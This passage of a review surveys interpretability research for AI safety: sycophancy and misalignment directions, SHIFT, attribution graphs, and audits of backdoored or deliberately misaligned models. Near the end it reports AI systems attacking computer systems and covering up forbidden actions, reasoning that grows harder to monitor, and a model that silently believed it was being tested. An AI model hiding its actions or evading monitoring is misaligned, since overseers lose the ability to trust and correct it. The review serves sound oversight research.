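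Sycophancy may not be a single property. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the direction for agreeing with false facts to the direction for agreeing with opinions. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.84 in Gemma but −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, each direction had much less effect on the other kind of sycophancy than on its own. As with truth, a direction that gives an accurate probe may not control behaviour. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that probes in the feed-forward layers were accurate, but their directions often had no meaningful effect on behaviour. Directions from attention heads worked better.

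Some broader character directions recur across models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play up to 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average vector for each. In all three, the main axis of variation ran from fantastical characters to roles resembling the usual AI assistant. The roles' positions along this axis correlated above 0.92 between any two models. Steering a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to adopt other identities, and strong steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

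To limit such effects, Lu and colleagues intervened only when a model's position on the axis left its normal range. This reduced harmful replies without lowering the models' capabilities. Schiffman was similarly selective when he reversed agreement.

### A shared direction for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported that models trained on different bad examples develop nearly the same direction for this misalignment. As Nadaf recounts, the cosine similarities between the directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing the direction at every layer cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data reduced their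 misalignment by 90% and 78%.

This looks much like the number direction, but all the models came from one original model. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared directions in versions of Olmo 3.1 32B and Qwen2.5 32B, each trained on one kind of bad example. They found that the similarity between directions also depends on the format of the training data.

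| Model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The last row is the most informative because the content is the same and only the format differs. Li and colleagues also tested removing directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.48% to 1.30% when they removed its own direction, but rose to 15.28% when they removed the direction found in the model trained on insecure code. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), which studied a different way of causing misalignment, also found separate directions for different domains.

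The difficulty may arise partly because directions found by comparing good and bad answers also reflect what the answers are about. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) warns that its direction may encode content or style. Nadaf avoided this by running Qwen2.5 14B on each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer's words were identical, the difference between the vectors had to come from the prompts. For each of four topics, including medicine and code, he kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. The four resulting subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would.

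Nadaf found these directions before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes his interventions more convincing. Removing the shared directions from the model's vectors throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned but still coherent.

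Removing the directions during fine-tuning had a serious drawback, because the model no longer learned the narrow behaviour it was meant to learn. Removing them only while an already misaligned model was answering eliminated just 36% of the misalignment. In a study by Drake and Eberstadt that Nadaf discusses, pushing a smaller model away from a similar direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%. They suggest that training overcompensated for the push. Flipping number in a finished model doesn't carry this risk, because its weights no longer change.

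### Where the standard holds

The table compares these directions with those for grammatical number.

| Property | Readable in new settings | Controls behaviour | Leaves other behaviour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical number | Yes, across several constructions | Yes, both ways | Yes, in BERT |
| Truth of simple statements | Mostly, in larger models | Yes, both ways | Not tested |
| Deception | Results conflict | Hardly tested | Not tested |
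| Sycophancy | Depends on the model | Yes, for some directions | No |
| Other character traits | Partly | Yes | Often not |
| Emergent misalignment | Between similar training sets | Yes, but removal can backfire | No, in Nadaf's test |

Researchers have also tied refusal, a model's declining of harmful requests, to a single direction.

The truth direction works most like the number direction, probably because changing one word in a template can make a statement true or false. The main weakness of directions for character traits is their lack of specificity. A vector that reduces sycophancy may still be useful, but researchers have to test what else it changes, and general ability scores are not enough to show that.

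Both sides of the dispute over emergent misalignment can be right if similar training data produce similar directions. Nadaf tested removal only on models trained to give bad advice, not on models trained on insecure code, so his results don't show whether a deeper shared structure exists.

The conflict over deception is harder to resolve because the studies differ in both training data and type of probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues' linear probes, trained on a large dataset, could be tested on the identical denials from Al Zami and colleagues. If these probes separated the lies from the honest replies, narrow training data would probably explain the earlier failures. If only the larger probes succeeded, a single direction would not correctly describe how models represent lying.

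## Whether circuits and features help with safety problems

After testing sparse feature circuits on agreement, Marks and colleagues used them to fix a classifier that relied on the wrong information. Safety researchers worry about a similar problem in models that learn from human ratings. Good behaviour and behaviour that merely wins the rater's approval may earn the same reward throughout training, in which case the training data can't show which one the model has learned.

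### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues built a classifier on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Its training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so it could get every example right by using gender alone. They then tested it on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

On the balanced set, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time, counting "professor" as "male" and "nurse" as "female". These figures imply that it classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses correctly, but only about a quarter of female professors and male nurses.

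Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's output, and keep those with the largest effects.
2. Inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the original data.

The first step is the same as for agreement, except that a biography has no partner sentence, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of setting each activation to zero instead of to its value in a partner. This gave them a circuit of 67 features. For each one, they read the passages on which it was most active and checked which words became more or less likely without it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.

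The table shows accuracy on the balanced set in percent. The ideal score for gender is 50, because half the people in each profession are men.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
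| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With further training, SHIFT did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, though it used no labelled examples of female professors or male nurses. Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them using gender labels. Before the further training, SHIFT lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses from about 99% to about 92%, judging by the figures.

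Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unwanted cues without knowing in advance what they are. But they set up the test themselves, so they knew the unwanted cue was gender. Someone without that knowledge might have kept some of the 55 features they removed. Gender is also easy to recognise from example passages. A feature for seeking a rater's approval might be much harder to recognise, and the SAE might not have learned one.

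### Whether SHIFT needs sparse autoencoders

Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. These "neurons" were the same output entries that later proved to be an unfair baseline for agreement. Removing 55 of them may leave most of the gender information in place, even if a researcher uses gender labels to choose them.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does not repeat SHIFT with hidden neurons, but one of its case studies is relevant. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct messages in which users described themselves, for example as someone who lifts heavy weights at the gym, and asked for an imaginary Wikipedia biography. They wrote the start of the reply, up to the field for gender, so that the model's next word had to be its guess. They then traced that word back to individual neurons.

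Each neuron's score measures how well its contribution to the answer separated one gender from the others. A neuron in layer 24 separated male users perfectly, scoring 1.000, and its automatic description mentions gender markers. A neuron in layer 20 that responds to references to LGBTQ+ people scored 0.999 for non-binary users. So at least in this larger model, some hidden neurons have a recognisable connection to gender, as SHIFT requires.

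A neuron can get an extreme score without being specific to gender, though. Scores near 0 also count as informative, because a neuron can separate the groups by contributing less to one of them. The search flagged 16 neurons for non-binary users, and seven of these are among 12 that the team left out of its other circuits because they were active on every dataset. These seven contributed somewhat less to the answer "non-binary" than to the other answers, which was enough to produce an extreme score.

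The team also found that the model doesn't store its guesses about a user at any fixed word position. Someone monitoring an ordinary conversation would therefore not know where to look, unlike researchers running agreement experiments, who know to check the subject and the last word before the verb.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides more direct evidence that neurons can be useful. Shone and Dunlap treat each hidden neuron's output as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. They chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions, and the J-lens, a tool for reading out the concepts present in a model's intermediate layers.

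The J-lens averages slopes over many word positions to get one linear map for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that mostly discards groups of positions with poor readings. It also computes the slopes by relevance propagation, as RelP does.

The neurons Shone and Dunlap tested generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Because these neurons need no additional training, the results weaken the case for training an SAE first. But the results don't show that neurons would match SAE features at every task. In the earlier comparison with transcoders, learned features were much better at picking out specific phrases.

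### Tracing a single answer

SHIFT looks for features that matter across a whole dataset, whereas an attribution graph is meant to explain one answer to one prompt. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes free software for building such graphs in models with up to 14 billion parameters. One of its examples is agreement in the prompt "The keys on the cabinet".

The graph consists of transcoder features, often from cross-layer transcoders, which read the input of one feed-forward layer and help to predict the outputs of that layer and later ones. The software runs the model on the prompt and then freezes the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they took. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of earlier features, so the direct effect of one feature on another is exact:

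direct effect = activation of the earlier feature × change in the later feature's input per unit of activation.

Suppose a plural feature at "keys" has an activation of 3, and an attention head at "cabinet" gives "keys" a weight of 0.5. With a weight of 1, the head would add 0.4 to a later feature's input for each unit of activation, so the direct effect is 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The software works backwards from the most likely next words and drops the weak connections. The user groups the remaining features by apparent meaning and can test the grouping by changing their activations.

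Freezing attention makes the calculation exact, but the graph then treats the attention weight of 0.5 as fixed and doesn't explain why the head attended to "keys" rather than "cabinet". The circuits for agreement in Gemma and Pythia-1b have the same gap. In a safety investigation, the missing explanation could be the important part, because a graph might show that a detail of the prompt influenced the model's answer without showing why the model attended to that detail.

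Hanna and colleagues also point out that transcoders reproduce the feed-forward outputs imperfectly, so the graph contains error nodes that nobody can interpret. If much of the influence on an answer comes from these nodes, the graph may miss important mechanisms.

Hidden neurons avoid such errors because they are part of the model itself. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs to study how a model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeated this with neurons in Llama on 50 such questions. For the Dallas question, the search returned 257 neurons. The team picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

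They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups could change the model's top answer. When the team suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named state capitals, but of other states. Changing one neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on more than half of all the questions.

The word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so someone who read only the text would not see this step. The main reason to expect circuits to help with oversight is that they can reveal such steps. But the researchers already knew the model had to get from Dallas to Texas, and they set aside 234 of the 257 neurons.

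Another of their case studies shows how much this prior knowledge helps. On 10,000 addition problems, they found neurons that contribute to the answer only when the sum ends in a particular digit. The automatic description of the neuron for sums ending in 7 is about years in texts on presidents and history, so nobody searching the descriptions for arithmetic would have found it. They found it by sorting the problems by the last digit of the sum. Researchers looking for a hidden goal have no such labels to sort by.

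### Audits of models with planted faults

In an audit, the investigator doesn't know what is wrong with the model, or whether anything is. Researchers can plant faults in a model to test whether looking inside it reveals anything that talking to it would not.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to make internal vectors readable as ordinary text. They start with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a vector h into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making

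distance between h and the rebuilt vector

as small as possible. A description that leaves out important information should make the second copy's task harder, so the descriptions tend to become more informative during training.

This training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. A false detail may go unpenalized if the second copy ignores it, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so in its replies.

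They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than agents with the baseline tools. Some succeeded even without access to the data used to misalign the model, which is encouraging because such data may contain obvious clues.

Shone and Dunlap audited models by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models with backdoors (a particular input triggers the bad behaviour), emergent misalignment, and traits picked up through subliminal learning (from another model's seemingly unrelated output). The comparison helped an auditor find the planted behaviours. It probably works because fine-tuning largely reuses what the neurons already did, so a description written for the original model still applies.

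Shone and Dunlap's results on unlearning are the clearest example of a fault that developers can miss if they only ask a model questions. Unlearning methods are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks, and developers often judge them by whether the model can still answer questions on the topic. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, some through a mechanism like a backdoor, so a model that fails the questions may still have the knowledge.

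Comparing two versions of a model can also mislead. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers had earlier looked for the cause of emergent misalignment by starting with the SAE features whose activations changed most during the harmful fine-tuning. A feature can change a lot without causing any bad answers, just as a probe can find grammatical number in places where BERT doesn't use it. The newer work instead uses attribution, which estimates how much a feature contributes to an answer, as the work on agreement circuits does.

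Two earlier findings limit what these audits can establish. Asking models whether they had answered truthfully exposed false denials just as well as a trained probe did, so an internal method has to do better than careful questioning, not just casual conversation. Planted faults can also leave unusually clear traces inside a model, which would favour any method that compares the altered model with the original.

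### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team found designs that reconstructed a model's vectors more accurately and showed that SAEs still work on very large models. But it couldn't tell how a smaller reconstruction error affected the usefulness of the features.

SAEs worked poorly for unlearning, and classifiers built on them mostly had no advantage on unfamiliar data. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* cites Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) among the evidence that methods trained on labelled examples often do better than SAEs.

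SHIFT's success is consistent with these results. A method trained on labels needs examples that separate the wanted cue from the unwanted one, and SHIFT's training set had none. When such examples exist, a simple probe is usually the better choice. SAEs are more useful when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for, and the DeepMind team also found them useful for discovering unexpected things.

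Marks and colleagues tried this kind of search on a large scale. They automatically grouped passages in which Pythia-70M seemed to make its prediction in a similar way, and traced circuits for thousands of groups. In one group, the model predicts "to", and the circuit contains two separate mechanisms. One feature responds to words that can take an infinitive, such as "want", and another responds to the object of a verb or preposition. Marks and colleagues call evaluating such circuits an open problem, because there is no known right answer to compare them with.

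Hidden neurons and written descriptions of vectors are now alternatives to SAEs for discovery too, since they can also suggest what to look for without labelled examples. A useful comparison would test all three with auditors looking for the same unknown faults, and include a control group that can only question the model.

### How much understanding to aim for

These mixed results have divided researchers over how much of a model they should try to explain. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is optimistic about explaining whole networks, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model in which almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements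 to the model's architecture, with the same size and training data. He now thinks that researchers can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, understanding individual neurons would not by itself explain what a model does. In Pythia-1b, the neurons in the agreement circuit have fairly clear roles, yet the circuit accounts for much less of the model's behaviour when "often" comes before the verb. Researchers would still need to know which neurons work together in which situations.

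Another approach is to build models that are easier to explain. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most connections have a weight of zero, to make their circuits small. The Transluce team suggests that mainstream designs may be moving in a similar direction, since many large models now send each input through only some of their feed-forward components. But safety researchers need explanations of the models that companies use, and specially trained models help with this only if companies adopt them or if their circuits resemble those of ordinary models.

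In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering, which aims for complete explanations, to problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. They argue that nearly complete reverse engineering is still far out of reach, and that the useful results so far came from very incomplete understanding. They now try simple methods first, but still leave room for curiosity-driven projects and don't claim that ambitious work should stop.

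One commenter objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might have dropped them if they had considered only plans likely to produce benefits within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that many people expect partial methods to reduce the risks from AI substantially.

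Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to explain the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It now prioritises work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

Part of the reason is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey notes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

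These arguments are about urgency and don't show that complete explanations are impossible. How complete an explanation has to be depends on its purpose. A monitor that flags suspicious conversations for human review can be useful even if we understand only a few of the model's features. Showing that a model has no hidden goal is much harder, because the goal could be in the part of the model that remains unexplained. Even for agreement in Pythia-1b, averaging out the whole circuit left about a fifth of the preference for the right verb.
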